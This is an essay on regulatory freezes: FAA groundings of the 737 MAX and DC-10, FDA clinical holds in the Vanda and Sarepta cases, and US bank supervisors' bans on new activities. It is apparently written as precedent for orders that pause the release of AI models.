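The main US court case from the FAA's review of the grounded MAX concerned the evidence for lifting the order. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the documents the FAA was relying on under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA found more than 100 documents. It released some and withheld or redacted most under the Act's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government.

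Flyers Rights sued in 2019 and lost in the district court in 2021. On June 30, 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington also ruled for the FAA. Judge David Tatel wrote the opinion and rejected four arguments.

The group first argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy. FAA officials had promised "transparency", and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel held that these general statements were far from an explicit promise to release the documents.

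Flyers Rights also sought the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions, arguing that the FAA had not obtained these from Boeing. Tatel agreed that the FAA wrote the comments but concluded that the exemption still applied because they would reveal Boeing's technical information. He added that an agency can often release at least part of such comments.

Third, the group argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance amounted to secret law, which agencies may not keep. Tatel answered that Boeing had developed these methods for the MAX alone, and nothing obliged the FAA to accept them for any other aircraft. Finally, the group claimed that the FAA could have released more by separating confidential passages from the rest. It offered no evidence for this, and the FAA had explained that the remaining fragments would be meaningless.

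The legal reasoning is convincing. But although anyone can read what Boeing had to change, independent engineers cannot see most of the data showing that the changes work. The FAA had accepted Boeing's account of MCAS once before, with terrible results, and six aviation safety experts supported Flyers Rights in court. Boeing replied that disclosure would give competitors its design details and its testing and certification methods. The foreign authorities' reviews provide a partial check, though the public has to trust those authorities as well.

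An AI developer could cite this ruling to claim the same exemption for test results that it gives the US government but normally keeps private. The evidence for lifting a future release freeze may then also stay secret.

### The DC-10 in 1979

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed while taking off from Chicago's O'Hare airport, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The left engine had torn away from the wing together with its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine, and had cut hydraulic and electrical lines. Part of the left wing's lifting surface then retracted, which raised the speed the wing needed to stay in the air. The crew did not know this and slowed down, which is normally the right response to losing an engine, and the left wing stalled.

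Robb (1981), in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, describes how the FAA tightened its response over the next 12 days. On May 28 it told airlines to inspect the pylons. When the inspections revealed cracks and other defects, the FAA grounded all US DC-10s on May 29 until airlines had inspected them more thoroughly.

By June 2 investigators had linked a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. McDonnell Douglas recommended removing the engine before the pylon, but some crews used a forklift to remove both together. If they were off by a fraction of an inch when refitting them, they could crack the mount. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, responded by grounding only the aircraft that had been serviced this way, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

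An airline passengers' association had sued the FAA for leaving the DC-10 in service, and on June 5 a federal judge in Washington ordered the agency to ground it. That evening the FAA confirmed that two more American Airlines aircraft had cracks, which the first round of inspections had missed. At 2:20 a.m. on June 6 Bond decided to ground every DC-10 registered in the United States. Robb's account mentions only the cracks and public safety as reasons. The judge's order and the confirmation of the cracks came within hours of each other, so it is hard to tell whether Bond would have acted that night without the order.

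Bond used a stronger legal measure than Elwell did in 2019. He suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, which also invalidated the certificates for individual aircraft. Elwell banned flights but left the MAX's type certificate in place. The two measures had much the same practical effect on US airlines.

Some critics thought even this did not go far enough. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the whole aircraft re-examined "from nose to tail", Time reported, and its president accused the FAA of "lethargy".

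Bond restored the type certificate on July 13, after 37 days. The DC-10 returned much sooner than the MAX, probably because airlines could find most of the cracks by inspection and prevent new ones by dropping the forklift method. Boeing had to redesign a system and prove that the new version worked. However, the forklift method apparently did not cause the pylon damage found on one United Airlines DC-10. Inspection was also the condition for returning to service in January 2024, when the FAA grounded many 737-9s after a panel blew out in flight and cleared each aircraft once it had passed.

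### The ban on foreign DC-10s

Bond's suspension covered only aircraft registered in the United States. Later on June 6 he issued *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40*, which banned all DC-10s from US airspace, including those of foreign airlines. It took effect without notice or a hearing.

At first, foreign authorities followed the FAA in grounding the DC-10. Britain suspended its own DC-10 certificates, and a minister told Parliament that the aircraft would not fly until the Civil Aviation Authority was satisfied they were fit to, as Hansard's *HC Deb 11 June 1979 vol 968 c52W* (1979) records. On June 18, representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines met in Zurich, with three FAA observers, and approved a special programme of inspection and maintenance. Britain cleared its DC-10s on that basis the next day, and other European countries followed. European DC-10s could now fly everywhere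 except to the United States, where Bond kept his ban in place for more than three weeks after that.

British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair asked the appeals court in Washington to review the ban. They relied mainly on international agreements, especially the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation. Article 33 requires each country to recognise an airworthiness certificate issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum. Congress had required the FAA to act consistently with such treaties, so the airlines could win without persuading the judges that the DC-10 was safe.

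The government replied that the case was moot because Bond had lifted the ban on July 13. Robb applied the exception to mootness for brief disputes that are likely to recur. Five weeks was too short for a court to review the ban fully, and the airlines could reasonably expect another ban, because investigators are often unsure at first what caused a crash. The airlines had filed their petitions while the ban was still in force, and they hoped to claim damages later.

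On the main question, Robb held that the ban was illegal. Bond had never claimed that the European countries' standards fell below the international minimum, which was the only ground on which he could have rejected their certificates. The government offered several other justifications:

- It cited Article 9 of the convention, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. Robb read this as a power to keep out all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not to exclude one type because of doubts about its design.
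- It argued that the European certificates lost their basis when Bond suspended the American type certificate. Robb found no evidence that they depended on it, since Britain had asked for additional proof in several areas.
- It pointed to agreements with individual countries that allow urgent action if the other side is not maintaining safety standards. Robb accepted that such an accusation is diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government that wants to rely on it "must grasp that nettle".

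The court set the ban aside in 1981, two years after it had ended. It did not question the grounding of American DC-10s or the FAA's evidence about the cracks. The ruling would be of little direct use to an AI developer, because no treaty obliges countries to accept one another's safety approvals of AI models. The part on mootness is more useful, because it shows that a court can rule on a ban of about five weeks after it has ended, if someone keeps the case going. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit over Fable 5, so that case did not settle whether a court could do the same for an 18-day order.

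The FAA took a similar legal risk in 2019. Elwell's order banned every MAX, including foreign-registered ones, from flying in the United States, without finding that other countries' standards were too low. The issue hardly mattered then, because Canada, the European Union and dozens of other countries had already grounded the aircraft. The FAA was more careful when it lifted the order in 2020, saying it would use Article 33 to restrict a foreign MAX only if the aircraft's home authority did not require the new design or something at least as safe.

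## FDA clinical holds and two companies that fought the agency

Regulators grounded the MAX and the DC-10 after fatal crashes, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can often act before a drug has hurt anyone. When a company wants to test an unapproved drug on people, the agency can impose a clinical hold, which prevents the trial from starting or interrupts one already running. It imposes several hundred holds a year.

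Most companies under a clinical hold fix the problem and wait for the FDA to lift it. Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued over a hold on its drug tradipitant and lost in 2020. In July 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics refused the FDA's request to stop shipping its gene therapy Elevidys. The FDA could not use a clinical hold to stop those shipments because Elevidys was already on sale.

### How a drug trial starts

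The company or researcher responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, files an investigational new drug application (IND). It contains the trial plan, the results of animal tests and details of how the sponsor makes the drug. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(i) (2020), the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives this information. If the sponsor has heard nothing by then, it can start without the agency's approval.

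The sponsor does need the FDA's approval before selling the drug. US drug law thus applies a licensing rule to sales and a rule like a release freeze to testing, which can go ahead unless the agency forbids it. Even so, the FDA learns about every new drug a month before testing begins, and its staff review each application.

Section 355(i)(3) allows the agency to stop a trial "at any time" if it determines that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants or that another reason in its regulations applies. In judging the risk, it must consider the disease, the participants' health, the trial's design and the investigators' qualifications. A severe side effect may therefore be acceptable in a trial for people dying of cancer but not in one for healthy volunteers.

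### The grounds for a hold

Phase 1 trials are usually small and test mainly whether a drug is safe. The regulation, 21 C.F.R. 312.42, which eCFR reproduces, lists five grounds for holding one:

- The trial exposes people to an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The doctors named in the application are not qualified to run it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells those doctors about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
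- The application lacks information that the FDA needs to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to fertility or to a fetus.

Phase 2 and 3 trials test whether the drug works, usually in more people than Phase 1 trials. The FDA can hold them on any of the grounds that apply to Phase 1, or because the plan is clearly too poorly designed to meet its stated objectives.

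The FDA has the most discretion when it stops a trial for missing information, because it doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. The agency's *IND Application Procedures* includes several examples of this kind. Animal data may not support the proposed dose or length of treatment, or the sponsor may not have described the drug's impurities well enough for anyone to judge whether they are harmful.

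The FDA has broader powers over trials that lack the design needed for reliable evidence, such as a proper comparison group. It can put such a trial on hold if the trial draws participants away from a better one, if another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, or if the Commissioner decides that the trial would not be in the public interest. The last ground is very vague, but it doesn't apply to well-designed trials.

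A full hold stops all human testing under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one trial, a high dose or treatment beyond a certain number of weeks. When the FDA holds a running trial, the sponsor can't enroll anyone new, and participants should stop taking the drug unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. Officials have to consider people already taking the drug separately, because stopping a treatment suddenly can also be dangerous.

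### From the phone call to the FDA's answer

The FDA commits to discussing the problem with the sponsor before issuing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The head of the reviewing division can then impose the hold by telephone, with a brief explanation. A written explanation must follow as soon as possible and within 30 days. The statute also requires the agency to specify the information on which it based the decision.

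To end the hold, the sponsor corrects the deficiencies or otherwise satisfies the agency that the trial can proceed. It sends the FDA a "complete response", which must address every issue in the hold order. The agency then has 30 days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons in writing. Congress added this deadline in 1997, and the FDA put it into its regulations the next year.

A new trial can begin if the FDA does not respond, but a trial on hold stays stopped even if the agency misses its deadline. Reviewers also have some control over the deadline because they decide whether a sponsor's response is complete. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), the agency added to its internal procedures a timeframe for telling sponsors that a response is incomplete.

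A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider or use the agency's dispute resolution process. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the agency may declare the application inactive. To terminate an application, the FDA normally has to propose the termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond and, if it rejects the response, offer a hearing. When people are in immediate and substantial danger, it can terminate the application first and offer the hearing afterwards.

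### How often the FDA imposes holds, and for how long

The FDA generally cannot disclose why it placed a drug on hold, because applications contain confidential business information. The public usually learns of a hold from the sponsor, often because the sponsor is publicly traded and must tell its investors. Lists built from company announcements therefore miss many holds, and counts from the agency's records are more reliable.

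According to FDA records, the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research received 1,410 first-time applications in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. The rate was 11.8% for drugs against rare diseases and 8.3% for the rest. Companies and academic researchers fared about equally.

The FDA often gave more than one reason in its hold letters. It cited problems with the plan for the human trial in 67 of the 125 cases, with the quality of the drug in 60 and with animal safety data in 39. Many of the failings were basic. In 22 cases the sponsor had not supplied proper certificates of analysis, which report the results of quality tests on the drug, and seven applications lacked all or most of the section on chemistry and manufacturing.

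The FDA most often imposed these holds because it lacked information or because the trial lacked adequate precautions. Few were based on evidence that the drug had harmed anyone. Only five of the 67 holds with clinical problems involved a known safety concern from earlier use of the drug or related drugs, although tests had revealed unacceptable toxicity in about a third of the 39 animal cases.

The FDA lifted 64 of the 125 holds within a year, after a median of 111 days and a maximum of 341. That median understates how long holds lasted because it excludes the 61 applications that did not resume within the year. With those included, the typical hold probably lasted closer to 11 months. Some sponsors withdrew their applications, and others may have had little money or interest left, so the agency wasn't necessarily responsible for the whole delay.

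The FDA holds cancer drugs at a similar rate. Awesome Capital (2024) cites an FDA analysis of 956 products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017. The agency put 75 of them, about 8%, on hold. Two-thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 trial began, usually over safety, the starting dose, plans for raising it, or who could take part.

Plant-based drugs do worse. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers all 739 applications for these drugs that the FDA received through 2020. About a quarter ended in an initial hold or a withdrawal, with almost no difference between cancer and other diseases. The figure combines the two outcomes and covers a much longer period, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.9% for 2013. Still, the gap is large. A possible reason is that it may be harder to show exactly what a plant extract contains.

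The number of holds has grown. Pink Sheet counted 540 hold letters in fiscal 2017, a third of them partial, up from 398 in 2014. The Wall Street Journal obtained higher figures through a freedom of information request: an average of 557 holds a year from 2011 to 2016, and 747 in 2022. The two sources evidently count differently. The Journal found that holds rose 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose 43%. Most of the increase therefore came from companies testing more drugs, and holds per application grew by only about 16%.

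Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reported that holds on gene therapies fell for a time, while those on ordinary drugs reached a 12-year high. Individual gene therapy holds can be long. For example, bluebird bio waited about a year for the FDA to lift one on its sickle cell treatment.

Another hold began in 2019 and stopped part of a trial in children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that monkeys given the therapy had damage in clusters of nerve cells near the spinal cord, although they showed no obvious symptoms. The researchers looked for symptoms of such damage in the treated children and found none. Only four of a planned 24 children had joined the high-dose group when the hold suspended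 enrollment. The FDA lifted the hold on July 30, 2021, after longer animal studies found that the damage did not get worse. The hold still cut the trial short, because by then the company had decided that the trial had met its overall objectives, and nobody else joined the high-dose group.

### Vanda's dispute over a nine-month dog study

Tradipitant blocks a receptor involved in nausea. Vanda licensed it from the drug maker Eli Lilly and tested it as a treatment for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. Gastroparesis can last for years, so Vanda wanted to know what would happen if patients kept taking the drug.

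In April 2018 Vanda asked to let participants in a four-week trial of tradipitant continue for another 52 weeks. The FDA replied that it lacked safety data for use beyond three months, and Vanda cut the extension to eight weeks. It asked for 52 weeks twice more that year. According to *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit* (Mezher, 2020), the agency imposed a partial hold in December. Vanda had to complete a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent animal, in practice dogs, before anyone could take the drug for longer than 12 weeks. Shorter trials could continue.

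The FDA wrote that such studies "are required" under a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Vanda Pharmaceuticals refused and sued on February 5, 2019. Its *Complaint to Set Aside Agency Action and for Declaratory Relief* (2019) argued that the law allows a hold only if the FDA finds an unreasonable risk or relies on a properly adopted regulation, and that a guideline meets neither condition. Vanda also argued that the agency had given no adequate scientific basis for its demand and that the study would waste dogs' lives.

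The argument about the guideline had merit, because the FDA's own wording suggested that it had treated a recommendation as binding. But the hold letter also cited the regulation on clinical holds, under which missing safety information is enough to justify a hold. The case therefore depended on whether the FDA had used the guideline as a rule or only as scientific advice about what information it needed.

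The FDA asked the court to send the matter back so it could deal with procedural problems and explain its reasoning fully. Vanda wanted the judge to cancel the hold in the meantime, but the agency asked to keep it in force, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Doggone Shame for Vanda*. In March 2019 the court granted the FDA's request and paused the lawsuit for 45 days.

The agency's new explanation was much stronger. Its scientists wrote that the existing non-rodent studies showed "troubling indications of toxicity". They thought short human trials might be safe enough, but before people took the drug for a year, they needed to know whether these signs worsened in animals over a longer period.

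### Why the court upheld the hold

Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the FDA on January 31, 2020. According to the opinion, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA based the hold on its conclusion that it could not properly assess the long-term risks without the animal study. Vanda could not win simply by pointing out that the FDA had never shown tradipitant to be dangerous.

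Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time and distrust reasons its lawyers supply later. Vanda argued that the FDA's new explanation was this kind of late justification. Bates disagreed because the proper FDA decision-makers had written it and expanded on their earlier decision. His ruling may be legally right, but it was hard on Vanda, which had to sue to get a full scientific explanation and then lost because of it.

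Vanda also complained that the FDA had added studies supporting the agency's position to the record but left out evidence from Vanda's complaint and from the Humane Society, an animal welfare group. Bates found that no law required the agency to add this evidence, which Vanda had "deliberately declined" to submit through the available procedures. A sponsor that expects to end up in court should therefore submit its scientific evidence to the agency first, even if it expects the agency to reject it.

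Bates accepted that some of the FDA's comments had made the guideline sound like a requirement, but he held that it was a general statement of policy because the original letter cited the regulation as its legal authority. Agencies can apparently follow a guideline closely as long as they cite a binding regulation and give scientific reasons that fit the particular drug.

Finally, Vanda argued that the FDA had not shown that tests on dogs predict effects in humans. Bates answered that drug law is based on the assumption that animal tests can predict human results. The statute then referred to "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". In December 2022 Congress changed this to "nonclinical tests", which can include cell tests and computer models. The FDA can still ask for a dog study, but a sponsor would now have a better basis for proposing an alternative.

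Koblitz (2020) concluded in *Paw Shucks* that the court had deferred entirely to the FDA. That seems fair as to the science, though Bates did examine the agency's legal authority. A judge is poorly placed to decide how many months of dog data are needed to show that a year of human treatment is safe, so a sponsor with a purely scientific objection will usually have to persuade the agency.

### The 2025 re-review

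The dispute over the dog study continued for almost six more years. While the partial hold was in force, the FDA also denied tradipitant "fast track" status, which speeds up the review of drugs that could fill an unmet need in treating a serious disease. Vanda sued over that too, according to Hall Approved's *An opinion was released in case 23-5200, Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA*.

Vanda had more success with another drug. The FDA had refused, without a hearing, to approve the company's sleep medicine Hetlioz for jet lag. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled partly in Vanda's favor and overturned the denial. In its opinion (Garcia, 2025), the court accepted that the FDA can deny an application without a hearing, but only if there is no material factual dispute.

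In October 2025 Vanda and the FDA announced a framework for settling their disputes. The agency would quickly re-review a partial hold on long-term trials of tradipitant for motion sickness, and the two sides would pause or drop lawsuits, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Later that year the FDA lifted the hold, which had limited participants to 90 doses.

Vanda had argued that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction to movement. Someone who takes a pill before each voyage may take 90 pills over several years without taking the drug daily. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* reports that senior officials at the FDA's drug center agreed this was "acute" use, so Vanda no longer needed another six-month dog study.

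Vanda won because of how patients use the drug for motion sickness. The gastroparesis case was about whether dog studies are necessary for a drug that people take every day. The FDA did not concede that they are unnecessary, and Bates's ruling still stands. RTTNews' *FDA Removes Partial Clinical Hold On Tradipitant For Motion Sickness* traces the hold to December 2018, but the trials that the FDA restricted then had a different purpose and dosing pattern.

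It is hard to know how much the other lawsuits helped. The court's decision on Hetlioz gave the FDA a reason to settle, and the re-review came only after the agency and Vanda had negotiated over several disputes at once. But the argument about motion sickness was also sensible. If the agency could have accepted it earlier, Vanda lost time because the same officials kept defending their first decision. A review by people outside the original division might have helped sooner.

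### Sarepta refuses to stop shipments of Elevidys

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles. Patients receive a single infusion of a harmless virus that carries a gene into their cells, which then produce a shortened version of a missing muscle protein. The FDA approved Elevidys in 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. In 2024 the agency extended the approval to everyone aged four and over, including patients who could no longer walk, although a large trial had missed its main goal for improving movement.

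In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a teenager who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving its gene therapy Elevidys. It reported a second such death in June and stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who could not walk. In July a third death from liver failure became public. The patient was a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, which used the same type of virus.

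On July 18 FDA officials met Sarepta and asked it to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying it saw no new or changed safety signal in patients who could walk and would keep supplying them. Anthropic reportedly made a similar refusal a year later, when it would not pull Fable 5.

Sarepta and the FDA both had reasonable arguments. The two Elevidys patients who died were boys who could not walk, and Sarepta had already stopped supplying that group. These patients are usually older and heavier, so they receive more of the virus in total, which may partly explain why the deaths occurred among them. However, the man in the limb-girdle trial had a different disease and received a different therapy, so the FDA had some reason to suspect the virus that both therapies used. If the virus was the cause, boys who could walk might also be at risk. A gene therapy can't be removed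 after infusion, so a patient treated during the investigation could not undo the decision.

### Why the FDA asked instead of ordering

That same day, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on clinical hold. It could stop these therapies by order because they were unapproved. Sarepta's Elevidys used the same type of virus and was linked to more deaths, but the agency began by asking for a voluntary pause. A clinical hold applies only to human trials, so it could stop trials of Elevidys but not ordinary sales to hospitals.

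The law protects approved products much more strongly. For ordinary drugs, 21 U.S.C. 355(e) requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the government withdraws an approval on safety grounds. The government must find that the drug is unsafe or that, given new evidence, it has not been shown to be safe. The order must state these findings. The company can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the withdrawal normally stays in force during the challenge.

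In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can make an exception and suspend an approval immediately, offering an expedited hearing afterwards. He must first find an "imminent hazard to the public health", and he can't delegate this power to the FDA. By comparison, the head of an FDA reviewing division can impose a clinical hold by telephone because a form lacks safety data.

Unlike a pill, Elevidys is a biological product, which the FDA licenses under the Public Health Service Act. Under its regulations, the FDA can suspend such a license if it has reasonable grounds to believe that there are grounds for revoking it and that the product is a danger to health. The FDA therefore had a faster way to stop sales of Elevidys than it would have had for a pill. But it would still have had to justify stopping sales to boys who could walk, for whom the evidence was weakest. Asking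 the company to stop sales avoided that problem, at least while the company might agree.

A drug's legal protection increases as it moves towards the market. During testing, the FDA can hold a trial until the sponsor supplies the missing information. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, as with Hetlioz, it may owe the company a hearing if important facts are in dispute. After approval, the agency usually needs to present evidence against a product it has already judged worth its risks.

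This makes sense when patients depend on a treatment that works. It fits Elevidys less well, because for patients who could not walk, the FDA had granted only accelerated approval. The agency had relied on the amount of protein the therapy produced as a sign that it was likely to help, without waiting for proof that patients did better. Elevidys was legally a product on sale, but important questions about its benefits were still open, as they are for a drug in a trial.

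### The reversal and the new label

Sarepta's refusal lasted three days. On July 21 it agreed to pause all US shipments temporarily from the end of the following day, and said it wanted to preserve a productive relationship with the FDA. The company had been legally free to refuse the request, but it still needed the agency to lift the holds on its trials, approve a safety warning for Elevidys and review its other therapies. Its share price had also fallen sharply.

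The FDA had also been investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. His death might have been evidence of a danger to younger patients, which Sarepta said did not exist. On July 28 the agency announced that the therapy had not caused his death and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. The company did so, ending a pause of about six days for that group. Shipments for patients who could not walk remained suspended.

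In November 2025 the FDA approved a new label for Elevidys with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent type, about serious liver injury and liver failure. It also removed the approval for patients who can't walk, limiting the treatment to those aged four and over who can, and required Sarepta to run a further safety study.

The final restriction matched the limit Sarepta had set in June, before officials asked for a complete halt. This supports the company's view that the halt went too far. But in July neither side knew what the investigation into the Brazilian death would find, and six days is a short wait for a treatment that patients receive once. The same pause in a daily drug could have left patients without treatment, and the FDA would have had a harder time justifying it on the evidence it had.

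## Bank bans on new activities and new digital products

Banks depend on their supervisors even more than Sarepta depended on the FDA. Examiners regularly inspect a bank, read its internal records, rate its management and advise on whether it may merge or open branches. Because they judge the whole firm, they can stop a bank from starting something new without finding fault with the new product.

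Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is responsible for national banks, the Federal Reserve for bank holding companies and some state banks, and the FDIC for most other state banks. The FDIC also insures deposits, so it bears much of the loss when a bank fails.

### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and repaid everyone it owed. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund. In the 1980s, US supervisors let many failing savings institutions stay open with almost no capital, and taxpayers later paid much of the cost.

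In 1991 Congress created prompt corrective action, a system that automatically tightens the restrictions on a bank as its capital falls below set levels. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, is to resolve banks' problems at the "least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund.

The statute creates five capital categories and leaves most of the thresholds to the agencies. The OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) sets them for national banks. A bank is undercapitalised if it misses the minimum for any one of several ratios. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital by its total assets. A bank with $4 of this capital for every $100 of assets has a ratio of 4%.

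| Category | Leverage ratio | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No payments to shareholders that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The same limit on payments |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A recovery plan, limits on growth, and prior approval for acquisitions, branches and new lines of business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, an end to a risky activity or the dismissal of managers |
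| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less (a separate measure) | Usually a receiver, who takes over the bank, within 90 days |

The ban on new business applies to banks in the third capital category and below. Under section 1831o(e)(4), an undercapitalised bank may not "engage in any new line of business" without approval. Its supervisor can approve the proposal if it has accepted the bank's plan for restoring its capital, the bank is carrying out that plan, and the new business would help the plan succeed. Alternatively, the FDIC's board can decide that the proposal would serve the section's purpose of limiting losses to the insurance fund.

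A bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to decide. The first way can therefore take three and a half months before the supervisor considers a new product. The plan must rest on realistic assumptions and specify the kinds of activity the bank will engage in. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average in each of four consecutive quarters. The law caps the company's liability under the guarantee at 5% of the bank's assets or the amount needed to restore its capital, whichever is less.

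The supervisor doesn't have to show that the new business is dangerous, or even know what it is. This makes sense because the owners of a bank with little capital have little to lose. They keep the profit if a risky venture succeeds, but the insurance fund may have to pay if it fails. The bank can also calculate how much capital it needs for the restrictions to end. Neither Anthropic in June 2026 nor Boeing in March 2019 had nearly as clear a condition to meet.

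Automatic rules also make it harder for supervisors to delay. When a critically undercapitalised bank stays open beyond 90 days, the supervisor must document why another course is better, get the FDIC's agreement, and repeat the decision every 90 days. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must report on why the bank failed and how the agency supervised it.

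The system's weakness is that reported capital can look healthy until a bank is close to failure. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised shortly before depositors ran on it in March 2023. Capital also doesn't measure whether a bank's computers work. Congress partly allowed for these problems in section 1831o(g), which lets a supervisor treat a bank as one category lower if it finds, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that the bank is in an unsafe condition. An adequately capitalised bank with dangerous practices can then also face the ban on new lines of business, although that decision depends on the supervisor's judgement as well as the bank's capital figures.

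### Financial holding companies that fall below standard

Many US banks belong to holding companies. One that meets extra conditions can become a financial holding company, which may also own businesses such as insurers and securities dealers. The company and all its banks must be well capitalised and well managed. "Well managed" broadly means that examiners have rated both the management and the institution overall as satisfactory.

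Under section 4(m) of the Bank Holding Company Act (12 U.S.C. 1843(m), as reproduced by the Federal Reserve), the Federal Reserve's Board sends a company that no longer meets the requirements a notice describing the problem. The company has 45 days, unless it gets more time, to sign an agreement to meet the requirements again. Until the company corrects the problem, the Board may limit its activities in any way the Board considers appropriate.

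The Board's own regulation, reprinted in LegalFix's *§ 225.83*, turns part of this discretion into a standing ban. Without the Board's prior approval, the company may not start any additional activity reserved for financial holding companies or buy a company engaged in one. It can keep its existing businesses for now. The agreement must list the specific actions the company will take and a date for each. If the company has not corrected the problem within 180 days, the Board can order it to sell its banks, though the company may choose to give up the additional activities instead.

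This freeze is almost purely firm-based. A bank with poor management may lose permission to start an insurance business, even if nobody has criticised that business. The reasoning is that managers who can't run their present businesses safely are unlikely to run a larger group safely. That is sensible, but a management rating is less objective than a capital ratio, and the company can't calculate when its rating will improve.

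A separate provision restricts new activities for reasons other than safety. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, examiners rate how well banks serve the credit needs of their communities. If any bank in a group is rated less than satisfactory, the supervisor must prohibit the group from starting most new financial activities. Congress seems to have used permission to expand as a reward for meeting an unrelated obligation, which gives banks a reason to take a modest programme seriously.

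Supervisors can also limit a bank's growth without restricting its new products, as the Federal Reserve did with its cap on Wells Fargo's total assets from 2018 to 2025.

### Temporary orders and the ten-day route to court

A supervisor that objects to a particular practice can use a cease-and-desist order, but the ordinary procedure in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1818* is slow. The agency serves a notice of charges stating the facts and normally holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later. If it finds an unsafe practice or a violation of law, it can order the bank to stop and to correct the results. Under § 1818(b)(7), the order may also limit the bank's activities. A poor rating for management, asset quality, earnings or liquidity can count as an unsafe practice if the bank does not correct the deficiency.

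In urgent cases, the agency can issue a temporary order under section 1818(c), which takes effect as soon as it is served. The agency must first decide that the practice is likely to do serious harm before the ordinary proceedings finish, such as making the bank insolvent, weakening its condition or otherwise harming its depositors' interests. A temporary order usually lasts until those proceedings end. It can limit the bank's activities, so a supervisor could use one to stop a new product immediately.

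The bank then has ten days to ask a federal district court to suspend or narrow the order. Edgebrook Bank did this when it sought an injunction against a temporary FDIC order (Gottschall, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). After a final order, a bank has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. A bank that consented to its order cannot appeal.

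Outside these routes, section 1818(i)(1) forbids courts to "review, modify, suspend, terminate, or set aside" a notice or order under section 1818. The bar also covers prompt corrective action orders, except where the statutes themselves provide for review.

The Supreme Court applied the bar strictly in *Board of Governors v. MCorp* (1991). MCorp was a Texas holding company with failing banks. In October 1988 the Federal Reserve Board began proceedings against MCorp for not supporting its banks, and issued three temporary orders. The orders forbade MCorp to pay dividends or dissipate its non-bank assets without permission, and required it to use all its assets to support the banks that needed capital. By the end of March 1989 the Comptroller had found 20 of the banks insolvent, and MCorp was bankrupt. The Board then started a second proceeding over about $63.7 million in unsecured loans that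 two of the banks had made to an affiliate.

MCorp asked the courts to halt both proceedings, relying partly on bankruptcy law, which stops many legal actions against a bankrupt company. The appeals court also thought that the Board had exceeded its powers in the first proceeding and that this allowed the court to intervene. It cited *Leedom v. Kyne*, in which the Supreme Court had let a judge review an agency's action even though Congress had not clearly provided for review.

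Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for all the justices who took part, rejected both arguments. The bankruptcy rules exempt proceedings that enforce a government's regulatory powers, and requiring judges to check first whether each proceeding was legitimate would defeat the exemption. *Kyne* was different because the union in that case had no other adequate way to protect its rights, whereas MCorp could appeal if the Board issued a final order against it. Congress had also expressly barred the courts from intervening in MCorp's case, while in *Kyne* the government had argued only that a bar was implied.

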